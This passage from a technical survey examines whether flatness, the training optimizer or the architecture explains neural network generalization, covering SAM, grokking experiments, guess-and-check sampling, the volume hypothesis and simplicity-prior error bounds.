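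Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a network is. Suppose a model has one weight, the input is x = 1, and the loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score for the correct label. Raising the weight from 2 to 10 lowers adaptive sharpness from 0.42 to 0.0045 without changing the predicted label. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* notes that this effect can continue after the training error reaches zero, and puts the scores on a standard scale to avoid it.

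The same paper shows that the right measure of sharpness can depend on the data. In a simple linear model whose coefficients are each the product of two weights, one version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and another equals the largest absolute value. A small sum suits data where only a few inputs matter, and a small maximum suits data where many inputs matter.

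### Four possible roles

The claim that flatness causes generalization can mean at least four things, and different evidence bears on each.

| Role of flatness | Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Only flat networks generalize well | A sharp network that generalizes |
| Sufficient | Every flat network that fits the training data generalizes | A flat network that memorizes |
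| Selecting | A preference for flatness makes training end at a generalizing solution rather than a memorizing one | Training that seeks flatness and still memorizes |
| Accelerating | Seeking flatness brings generalization sooner, given another cause that makes it possible | No speed-up when that cause is present |

### Sharpness-aware minimization as an intervention

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced it, motivated by a bound on generalization. SAM minimizes the highest loss L within a distance ρ of the weights w:

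max L(w + ε), over all changes ε of length at most ρ

Finding the exact maximum would be too slow, so each training step approximates it:

1. Calculate the gradient and move a distance ρ uphill.
2. Calculate the gradient again at that point.
3. Return to the original weights and take a downhill step using the second gradient.

In the two-weight example, the highest loss within distance ρ = 0.1 of the weights is about 0.01 when both weights are 1, and about 0.5 when they are 10 and 0.1. SAM therefore favors the first pair, although both pairs compute the same function.

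SAM often improves accuracy on image tasks. To attribute the improvement to flatness, one would have to show that SAM made the networks flatter and did not lower their error in some other way.

SAM does not always make networks flatter. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained several image architectures with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. The regularized networks often reached sharper solutions, even by measures designed to withstand rescaling, yet generalized better. Part of the difference may come from confidence, since weight decay and augmentation can both keep a network's scores smaller. But they also found that sharpness can depend on the function a network has to learn. In a simple two-class task, tighter boundaries between the classes made networks sharper even when the networks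 generalized perfectly.

SAM can also help in ways that flatness does not explain. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied a task where each input is a list of +1s and −1s and the label is the product of the first two. In the main experiments, they trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples with 30 numbers each. They compared networks with and without biases (constants added before the ReLU) and with simplified versions of two kinds of normalization.

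| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did networks trained with SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes, given enough data | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Batch normalization | Yes, under a condition on the training set | Yes |
| Layer normalization | No | Yes |

When the network has biases, one of the flattest possible solutions has a separate neuron for each training example. Each neuron is active only for its own example, so the network outputs zero for every input outside the training set. Another, equally flat solution computes the correct rule with four neurons. In the experiment, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but generalized much worse.

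With layer normalization, some solutions that memorize are again as flat as ones that generalize, but this time SAM found a solution that generalizes. By Lipton's difference condition, flatness cannot explain why SAM reached that solution rather than an equally flat one that memorizes, so something else about SAM or the architecture must have made the difference.

### When flat solutions memorize

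The memorizing networks that Wen and colleagues constructed show that flatness is not always sufficient for generalization, but in some settings it is. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) studied two-layer networks without biases, trained on Gaussian inputs with low-noise labels that depend on only a few directions. They proved that any such network generalizes if it fits the data and its trace is within a constant factor of the minimum. For ReLU networks, they also identified a class of badly generalizing solutions whose trace is at least about √n times the minimum, where n is the number of training examples, and rescaling cannot remove that difference.

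They attribute the conflict with Wen and colleagues' result to its ±1 inputs, and argue that they can extend their own proof to networks with biases. This is doubtful, because the memorizing construction works whenever a flat boundary can separate each training example from all the others. Gaussian examples in many dimensions also meet this condition, because they are nearly at right angles to one another. The biases therefore seem to matter more than whether the inputs are discrete.

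The choice of loss matters too. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, considered n evenly spaced inputs with any labels at all, including pure noise. They constructed networks that fit every label with a score of size γ, and whose Hessian has a largest eigenvalue of at most a constant times

(n²γ + 1) × e^(−γ)

For 100 examples and a score of 30, this expression is about 0.00000003. Such a network can be arbitrarily flat and still have memorized noise. Earlier work had shown, however, that with squared error in the same setting, every solution that fits noisy labels perfectly is sharp. Qiao and Wang also proved that limiting the size of the weights restores a guarantee, so flatness alone does not explain the guarantee.

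### Is flatness necessary?

Some sharp solutions generalize better than flat ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* describes networks trained on 1%, 10% or all of MNIST's 60,000 training images. All of them fitted the smallest training set, so the researchers could compare their flatness using the loss on those 600 images. The network trained on all the images predicted best, but the region of low loss around it was much smaller than the one around the network trained on 1%. Networks trained with extra, wrongly labelled images were also sharp, but they predicted badly.

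These results refute the claim that only flat solutions generalize well, if flatness is measured on a fixed training set. A defender could still argue that flatness is necessary for any good solution that training can find from the available data, because training on the 600 images never led to the sharp, accurate solution.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested necessity by making networks sharper during training. They used relative flatness, a measure that considers one layer and allows for rescaling. Despite its name, lower values mean flatter solutions. In a network learning modular arithmetic, the measure fell sharply when the network began to generalize. Since this could have been a by-product, they also trained networks to minimize

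usual loss − λ × relative flatness

which rewards sharp solutions. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on held-out images stayed around 60% when the reward was present throughout, compared with a best of about 78%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the reward partway through training on CIFAR-10, accuracy recovered and the sharpness measure fell from about 2,210 to 1.9. They also ran a useful comparison, in which they stopped the network from grouping images tightly by class. This did not lower accuracy, so not every interference with training does harm.

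The experiment shows that rewarding this measure impairs generalization, but not that generalization requires flatness, because 60% accuracy is far better than guessing. Han and colleagues say that flatness is useful only if the network's features are representative of the data, and that encouraging flatter solutions does not substantially improve generalization.

The reward is also fat-handed. To make the measure practical, Han and colleagues used an upper limit on it, which for a single example is

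‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − ‖p‖²)

where W contains the final layer's weights, h is the activity entering that layer and p lists the predicted probabilities. A network can increase this quantity by enlarging its weights or by becoming less certain, and either could affect learning in ways that have nothing to do with flatness.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, identifies another problem. Probabilities depend only on the differences between the classes' scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. Adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore leaves the predictions and the exact relative flatness unchanged, but can make the upper limit arbitrarily large. Opazo shifted the weights of trained networks this way and compared each shifted network with its original. In all 45 pairs, the two networks' predictions diverged after a single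 training step with Han and colleagues' reward.

In Opazo's longer CIFAR-10 runs, the rewarded networks were 10.6 percentage points less accurate than controls, and accuracy rose by 11.9 points after the reward was removed and the planned optimizer changes took effect. The harm is therefore repeatable, but the runs did not consistently show the long delay seen in grokking. Opazo concludes that the results do not settle whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

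### Flat networks that never grok

In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) tested whether seeking flatness is enough to cause grokking. Harwani trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to add numbers modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. Each run used SAM, weight decay, both or neither.

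None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalized, and neither did any of the 20 runs without SAM or weight decay. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalized. The table gives averages for one-layer networks learning addition modulo 97, with a SAM radius of 0.75.

| Training | Runs that generalized | Held-out accuracy | Largest eigenvalue | Relative flatness (lower is flatter) | Epochs needed |
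|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 | 26% | 0.0017 | 26.8 | – |
| SAM | 0 of 5 | 36% | 0.00004 | 0.26 | – |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.16 | 15.2 | 11,169 |
| Both | 5 of 5 | 99.8% | 0.92 | 784 | 3,290 |

The flattest networks memorized while the sharpest generalized, which is strong evidence that a preference for flatness does not select solutions that generalize on this task. This result also counts against Han and colleagues' claim that flatness is necessary for generalization, because by their own measure the networks trained with both methods were about 3,000 times as sharp as those trained with SAM alone.

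A defender of the flatness explanation could reply that the memorizing networks only looked flat because they were very confident. Harwani criticizes relative flatness for depending on confidence, but the largest eigenvalue also depends on it. Without weight decay, the networks' scores can keep growing, which makes both measures smaller. A measure that corrected for confidence might rank the networks differently, but SAM alone still did not make any of them generalize.

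Adding SAM to weight decay sped up generalization. At a radius of 1, one-layer networks learning addition modulo 97 generalized in about a quarter of the epochs. For two-layer networks, the speed-up was at most about twofold. Each SAM step requires two gradient calculations, so the speed-up in computation is roughly half the speed-up in epochs. Harwani found similar trends on image and text tasks, but did not isolate what caused generalization there.

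Flatness may not have produced the speed-up. In the table, the networks trained with both SAM and weight decay ended up sharper than those trained with weight decay alone. In two-layer networks, adding SAM did make the final solutions flatter, but the speed-up was smaller. SAM may have kept the networks flatter earlier in training, which measurements of the final weights cannot show.

### Equal flatness, different norms

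Harwani also proved a theorem about why weight decay might succeed where flatness fails, using the same task as Wen and colleagues. The memorizing network has one neuron per training example. The generalizing network has one neuron for each combination of the first few inputs. In both, exactly one neuron is active for each training example, and it contributes the same amount of curvature. With d inputs and a scale r that sets the size of the weights, both networks have

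trace = r² + (d + 1) / r²

Their weight norms differ, however. With r = 1, 30 inputs and 100 training examples, both traces are 32, but the squared weights add up to 87,200 in the memorizing network and 16 in a generalizing network with four neurons. Unlike a preference for a small trace, a preference for small weights can therefore distinguish the two networks.

The last part of the theorem gives a reason SAM might speed up learning. Gradient descent settles at a solution only if the curvature there is small enough for its step size, and SAM behaves as if the curvature were higher. With the same numbers, the largest eigenvalue of the memorizing network is 0.32. If the step size is 5, each step of gradient descent multiplies a small displacement by −0.6, so the displacement shrinks. With a suitable radius, SAM multiplies it by about −1.1, so the displacement grows and training leaves the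 memorizing solution.

But the theorem does not show that training would then settle at the generalizing solution. The four neurons in that network share the training examples, which concentrates the curvature in fewer directions and makes the largest eigenvalue at least 1. Even ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 5 would move away from that solution. The theorem also assumes squared error, whereas the transformers were trained with a different loss.

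The weight decay experiments do not prove that small weights lead training to generalizing solutions either, because weight decay is fat-handed, meaning that it changes other things besides the size of the weights. Harwani notes that another research group used a different optimizer and found generalizing solutions with much larger weights. Harwani therefore limits the causal claim to the kind of training tested.

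## Training algorithm or architecture

Gradient descent can favour small weights even without weight decay, and for linear models one can prove why. To test whether such a bias explains why deep networks generalize, researchers have replaced gradient descent with methods that lack the bias, such as random search. In most of these experiments, random search did much better than chance but worse than gradient descent. How much worse depended on the network and the amount of data.

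### Least-norm solutions in linear regression

Take a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and train it on one example with input (1, 2) and label 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit this example perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is

(prediction − 5) × (1, 2)

so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, each step halves the remaining error:

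| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 4.375 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Every other solution has the form (1 + 2t, 2 − t) for some nonzero number t, and its squared weights add up to 5 + 5t². Gradient descent has therefore reached the solution with the smallest norm. The same holds with more weights and examples, because any other solution differs from the final one by a vector at right angles to all the training inputs, so its norm is larger.

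The randomness of SGD doesn't contribute to this, because a step on any batch also moves the weights along the training inputs. The starting point does matter. Gradient descent from (2, −1), which also predicts 0 for the example, ends at (3, 1), whose squared weights add up to 10.

The bias also depends on the architecture. Suppose the model computes u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂ instead, which can represent the same functions as before except those with negative coefficients. If both weights start at 0.01 and the steps are very small, the coefficients end at about 0.02 and 2.49 instead of 1 and 2. Each weight now grows at a rate proportional to its own size as well as its input, so the weight on the larger input becomes much larger. Training comes close to minimizing the sum of the coefficients, whereas training the first model minimized the sum of their squares. The second model predicts better if only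 x₂ affects the label, and the first predicts better if the true rule is x₁ + 2x₂.

### The maximum-margin result and its limits

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss, which has no minimum. Once a linear classifier gets every training label right, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on linearly separable data makes the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which support vector machines are designed to find.

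An example with score s for the correct label contributes roughly e⁻ˢ to the gradient. An example with a score of 5 therefore contributes about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. This ratio increases as the weights grow, so late in training the direction of the weights depends almost entirely on the examples nearest the boundary.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result in 2020 to some deep networks, including ReLU networks without biases. For these networks, the theorem guarantees only that training approaches a solution meeting certain necessary conditions for a maximum margin, so the margin may be smaller than the maximum. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) suggests that such work may depend too much on particular pairs of optimizer and loss, since networks generalize with many different pairs.

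Theorems proving that training leads to good predictions are even rarer. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study matrix factorization, in which a simplified network has to recover a hidden table of numbers from weighted sums of its entries. Even in this simplified setting, they had only one theorem guaranteeing that gradient descent succeeds with ordinary random starting weights and realistic step sizes, and it covers only two-layer networks with no activation function. For networks that classify photographs, the evidence has to come from experiments.

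### Removing the randomness and changing the start

Replacing the optimizer is a fairly clean intervention because the architecture and training data can stay the same. It affects test error only by changing which function the network learns. The new optimizer may have its own bias, though, so the result depends on which one is used.

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed the randomness of SGD by using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in every batch. With data augmentation, ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, classified 95.68% of held-out images correctly, about as well as with a strong version of SGD. When they also removed the randomness from the augmentation, accuracy stayed above 95%.

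Enlarging the batch was not enough. Full-batch training with standard settings did badly, so they trained for more steps, limited the size of the gradient and added an explicit penalty. Earlier work had found that SGD with step size η behaves approximately as if it were minimizing

loss + (η / 4) × average squared length of the batch gradients

and the penalty was meant to reproduce this effect. The experiment shows that random batches are not necessary for good generalization on CIFAR-10. It does not show that SGD's bias is unimportant, because the penalty may have acted as a backup cause, doing the same job by another route.

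Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, kept SGD and changed the starting weights. They trained networks first on randomly labelled copies of the training images, with some pixels blanked out, and then on the true labels. The table gives ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Plain SGD and SGD with any one of the three additions reached at least 99.9% training accuracy.

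| Training on the true labels | From random weights | From weights fitted to random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

The two plain SGD runs used the same architecture, true labels and algorithm, so the starting weights must explain the 29-point difference. From the bad start, plain SGD changed the weights by only about 21% of their final size, compared with 95% from a random start. This resembles the linear case, where gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its starting point. Plain SGD therefore tends to find good interpolators only when it starts from ordinary random weights. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization matters more than researchers had assumed, because it lets training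 escape the bad region.

### Guess and check

Other researchers trained networks without gradients. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that a convolutional network trained with 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient ones always generalized far better than a linear model. In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested guess and check, which draws weights at random until a draw fits all the training data. Its only bias comes from the architecture and the distribution from which the weights are drawn. They found that it generalized about as well as gradient descent, and proposed the volume hypothesis, that most weight settings that fit the training data also generalize well.

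Guess and check is practical only for tiny training sets. Coin flips would match 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 labels once in about 4.3 billion.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had drawn the starting weights uniformly from −1 to 1, a much wider range than usual. Such large weights produce large scores, so the loss and its gradient are almost zero as soon as a network gets every training label right. SGD then stalls with the network's decision boundary close to the training examples. Guess and check is unaffected because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number never changes the labels these networks predict.

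Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 images. With the earlier study's starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check barely changed. They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, and almost all of these networks improved. On this task, only a small part of the solution space generalizes as well as the solutions SGD finds.

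Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Greater width improved accuracy under SGD but had little effect under guess and check, which suggests that width helped by changing which solutions SGD reached. Extra layers lowered accuracy under guess and check, and either lowered it or made no difference under SGD. They attribute this to the architecture, but this inference is weaker than the one about width, because the two methods could get worse for different reasons. The experiments used at most 32 training images, so they are weak evidence about why deep networks do well on large datasets. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

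### A case where width and depth have opposite effects

Alexander and colleagues proved that the volume hypothesis can be true or false depending on the shape of the network. In their experiments, a network had to recover a hidden table of 25 entries from 15 weighted sums of them. Many tables fit the same 15 sums, but the hidden one had rank one, meaning that all its rows were multiples of a single row. The network represented its answer as a product of matrices, and its width was the size of the inner matrices.

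In a product of wide random matrices, each entry is a sum of many nearly independent terms. As the width grows, the entries behave more like independent random numbers, so matching the 15 sums provides no information about the rest of the table. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check then does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent provably recovers the table in some of the same cases, so the optimizer accounts for the difference in those cases.

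Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so a draw that matches the sums is probably close to the hidden table. The chance of failure falls at least as fast as 1/depth. The architecture is enough in this case, but only because the theorem assumes that the hidden table has the structure that deep products tend to have. Both theorems apply only to simplified networks, and the one about width does not cover ReLU.

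In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found support for the volume hypothesis with larger training sets. They used methods from molecular simulation to estimate entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weights with a given training loss and test performance. On four tasks, typical low-loss networks matched or beat those that SGD found. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one task it disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

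### Counting solutions with Wang–Landau sampling

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the conflicting results came from the amount of training data, and tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They used networks in which every weight is +1 or −1, so the volume of a set of solutions is the number of networks in it. Their base network has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights, which makes 2^75,958 possible networks.

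The quantity of interest is g(A, Q), the number of networks that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. Among networks that classify every training image correctly, this number peaks at one test accuracy and falls steeply on both sides. Guess and check would therefore almost certainly produce a network with about that test accuracy, if anyone could run it for long enough.

To estimate g they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. Suppose 1,000 networks have one pair of accuracies and only ten have another. A walk that keeps flipping random weights would spend about 100 times as long among the 1,000. It would divide its time equally if it accepted every move towards the smaller group but only 1% of moves towards the larger one. The acceptance rates that even out the visits therefore reveal the relative sizes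 of the groups. The algorithm finds them as follows:

1. Give every pair (A, Q) the same estimate of g.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, here usually three to nine, and calculate the new accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old pair) / g(new pair), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, initially about 2.718, which makes a return to that pair less likely.
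5. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root and start counting visits again. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and sometimes exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps per walk.

The table compares the typical randomly sampled solution with the average result of full-batch gradient descent adapted to ±1 weights. Fashion-MNIST is the set of clothing images.

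| Dataset and network | 30 images: random / gradient | 300 images: random / gradient | 600 images: random / gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
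| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the data increased. On MNIST, it fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600 for the base network, although for the deeper network it rose from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

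However, a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. With 30 MNIST images, the base network made 1.7 times as many mistakes under random sampling as under gradient descent, and with 600 images it made 2.2 times as many. Measured by this ratio, the advantage of gradient descent grew for all three networks on MNIST and shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The experiment makes it plausible that the amount of data explains part of the earlier conflict, but it does not show that the two methods would perform equally well with 60,000 images. Networks with ordinary weights might also behave differently.

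SGD's random batches gave no consistent benefit either. On MNIST, full-batch gradient descent had higher average accuracy than SGD in all nine comparisons. Greater width usually improved the randomly sampled solutions slightly, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments, so whether width helps only through the optimizer remains unsettled.

### Why one small solution guarantees many large ones

Even if most solutions generalize, one still has to explain why. Pakman and colleagues call volume, as a basic explanation, "either tautological or ill-defined", because whether a solution generalizes depends on the new data as well as the training set. They attribute the large volume of good solutions to the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions.

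Madhow and Wang prove a version of this for ReLU networks. Their learner picks weights uniformly at random from all those within a fixed range that fit the training data. Given enough examples, it generalizes if a much smaller network can compute the target function.

Suppose 10 units per layer are enough to compute the target, and the network has 1,000 per layer. One can copy the small network into the first 10 units of each layer and switch off the other 990 with negative biases and very small incoming weights from the first 10. The 990 units then output zero, so the weights leading out of them have no effect and can take any value. Of the million weights between two layers, 990,000 are free and only 10,000 have to be close to particular values. Earlier proofs required discrete weights. Madhow and Wang show that the restricted weights can vary continuously within narrow intervals while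 the network still computes nearly the same function.

Let the small network have width w and depth d, and the large one width W and depth D. About wWD weights are restricted. If each has to lie within a fraction 1/q of its range, then roughly

share of weight settings that copy the small network ≥ q^(−wWD)

A network that is wrong on a share t or more of new cases fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ. On average, therefore,

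share of weight settings that fit the data but have error t or more ≤ e^(−tn)

When tn is well above wWD × ln q, the copies vastly outnumber the bad solutions. Up to constants, the error of a randomly chosen solution is then at most

wWD × ln q / n

where ln q grows at most in proportion to d, apart from logarithmic factors. Since a network of this size has about W²D weights, the limit can be far lower than one based on counting them all.

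The theorem assumes that the labels are correct and that the small network matches the target closely on every possible input. An output counts as wrong if it differs from the target by more than a chosen tolerance. Under these assumptions, the architecture and a simple target are sufficient for generalization, without any contribution from the optimizer. But the theorem requires a lot of data. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 5, wWD is 50,000, so the limit is vacuous for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 even without the other factors. The limit also rises with W, so it cannot explain why wider networks often do better. It is compatible with Alexander and colleagues' result on width, since for a fixed amount of data it guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough.

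Madhow and Wang also allow someone to corrupt m of the labels, which the random solution still has to fit. To show that many good solutions remain, they add narrow spikes to the small network. Each spike corrects the output at one corrupted example and is zero almost everywhere else. The combined network fits the wrong labels, is right on most new cases and is still small enough to have many copies. (The spikes are only a device in the proof, and a randomly chosen solution need not contain them.) The large network needs some extra width and a wide enough range of weights, and the limit becomes roughly

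W × (wD + m) / n

times logarithmic factors and the small network's depth. So fitting a few wrong labels need not ruin a network's predictions. If a constant share ε of the labels is wrong, however, the limit is at least about Wε. For a network 1,000 units wide, it is vacuous unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. It therefore does not explain why networks that fit much noisier labels can still predict fairly well.

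### What the optimizer contributes

In Peleg and Hein's comparison, guessing gives about 50% accuracy, random solutions 82.8% and SGD 96.3%. Random solutions therefore gain about 33 points over guessing, and SGD adds about 13 more. With large starting weights, however, SGD added less than one point on the same task. In the two-weight example, rewriting the model changed which solution the same algorithm reached. The optimizer therefore has no fixed share of the credit, and one can only say how much replacing it would change the error for a given architecture, starting point and dataset.

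For small networks with standard starting weights and up to a few hundred training images, gradient descent causes lower test error than random sampling of solutions. The evidence is good because researchers changed how solutions were found while keeping the architecture and data the same. Random batches are not the cause, at least when other training settings compensate for their absence. The architecture explains why even random solutions do much better than chance on these tasks, provided the data suit the functions it favours.

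Nobody can run the same comparison on a full-size network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that randomly drawn weights have a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. This is compatible with the volume hypothesis, which compares good solutions with bad ones, not with all possible weights. They also found that overfitted networks occupy smaller regions than networks that generalize well, as the hypothesis predicts, but this correlation does not show that training ends in the larger regions because of their size.

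## Simplicity priors and the gap in the argument from simplicity

Random search can find a good network only if random weights often produce functions that suit the data. The simplicity-prior explanation for why they might is that random weights mostly produce simple functions, and simple functions suit most real data. Sampling experiments support the claim about weights, at least for small networks. The claim about data is harder to defend, and some philosophers argue that the word "simple" makes it look more secure than it is.

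### Many weight settings, one function

A network's weights determine its function, but many weight settings give the same function. For example, the rescaling that makes a network sharper changes its weights but none of its outputs. If only the predicted labels matter, most tiny changes to the weights also leave the function unchanged. The space of weights therefore divides into regions, one for each function. A function's prior probability is the chance that randomly drawn weights fall in its region.

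Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, estimated these probabilities for a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and one output, also 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 such lists, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If all of them were equally probable, ten billion random draws of the weights would almost certainly never give the same function twice. In fact, some functions came up again and again. Their probabilities closely followed the formula

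probability of the r-th most common function = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 × r)

which gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. Extrapolated to the rarest functions, the formula implies that probabilities vary by 39 orders of magnitude.

Checking whether the common functions were simple requires a measure of complexity. The ideal one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the 128 bits, but no algorithm can calculate it in general. The experiment used Lempel–Ziv complexity instead, which roughly counts how many new patterns appear as the bits are read from left to right. A list that repeats 01 has low complexity, while a list of coin flips has high complexity. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

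An argument from algorithmic information theory suggests the form of the relationship:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the approximate complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the architecture. The argument predicts only that if random networks produce some functions more often than others, the more frequent functions will be simple. It does not prove that random networks have such a bias, and the evidence that they do comes from sampling.

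### From prior probability to a limit on error

A function's prior probability can limit its error. Zhang, Reid and colleagues trace the result to David McAllester's work in 1998, and the proof is short. Assign a probability P(f) to every function before seeing the data. A function with true error ε fits n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Call f misleading if it fits all the training examples even though its true error is greater than

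(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / n

Substituting this value for ε shows that f has at most a δ × P(f) chance of being misleading. The prior probabilities add up to at most 1, so the chance that any function at all is misleading is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every interpolator with prior probability 2^(−K) satisfies

true error ≤ (K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.14 if K is 10,000 bits. If K is 100,000 bits, the limit is about 1.39, which is vacuous. The limit reaches 1 when K is about 72,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes.

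The theorem holds for any prior, including one that favours nonsensical functions. At most 2^K functions can have a prior probability of 2^(−K) or more, so only a few functions can be highly probable, and the limit is low only if one of them fits the data. One of them almost never fits random labels. Describing 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, so K will almost certainly be close to that or higher whatever the prior, which puts the limit at about 2.3 or higher.

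Wilson notes that the theorem's bound can also be evaluated with a prior that played no part in training. A short description of a trained network therefore limits its error but does not show that a preference for short descriptions led training to that network.

Zhang, Reid and colleagues used an estimate of the network's own prior. They trained networks on images of digits, cars and cats, adding different numbers of wrongly labelled images to make some networks generalize worse. The logarithm of P(f), the learned function's probability under the prior, followed test error much more closely than sharpness did, even when they changed the optimizer. But the wrong labels affect both P(f) and test error, so the relationship is still a correlation.

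### Weakening the prior

Testing whether the simplicity prior is a cause requires changing the prior. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) does this with tanh networks, again on functions of seven 0-or-1 inputs, by drawing the weights from a bell curve and varying its standard deviation σ. When σ is large, the networks enter a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and complex functions become more probable.

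They compared σ = 1 with σ = 8 in networks with ten layers, each 40 units wide. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it fitted all 64, tested it on the rest, and repeated this from 1,000 random starts. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 training labels, and picking one of these at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs. When the target was simple, the networks with σ = 8 generalized significantly worse than those with σ = 1. They usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the networks with σ = 1 usually learned simpler ones. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

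Surprisingly, the change made a large difference even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function at σ = 8. The reason is that the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally probable. This is close to what Mingard and colleagues found at σ = 1. But if the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 120 would together be about a million times as probable as those of complexity 20, so even a very strong preference for simple functions can be too weak to offset the greater number of complex ones.

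However, σ also sets SGD's starting weights, so the manipulation is fat-handed, meaning that it changes more than the prior. Peleg and Hein found that large starting weights made SGD generalize worse but barely affected guess and check, which depends only on the prior. Large starting weights could also have caused some of the harm at σ = 8.

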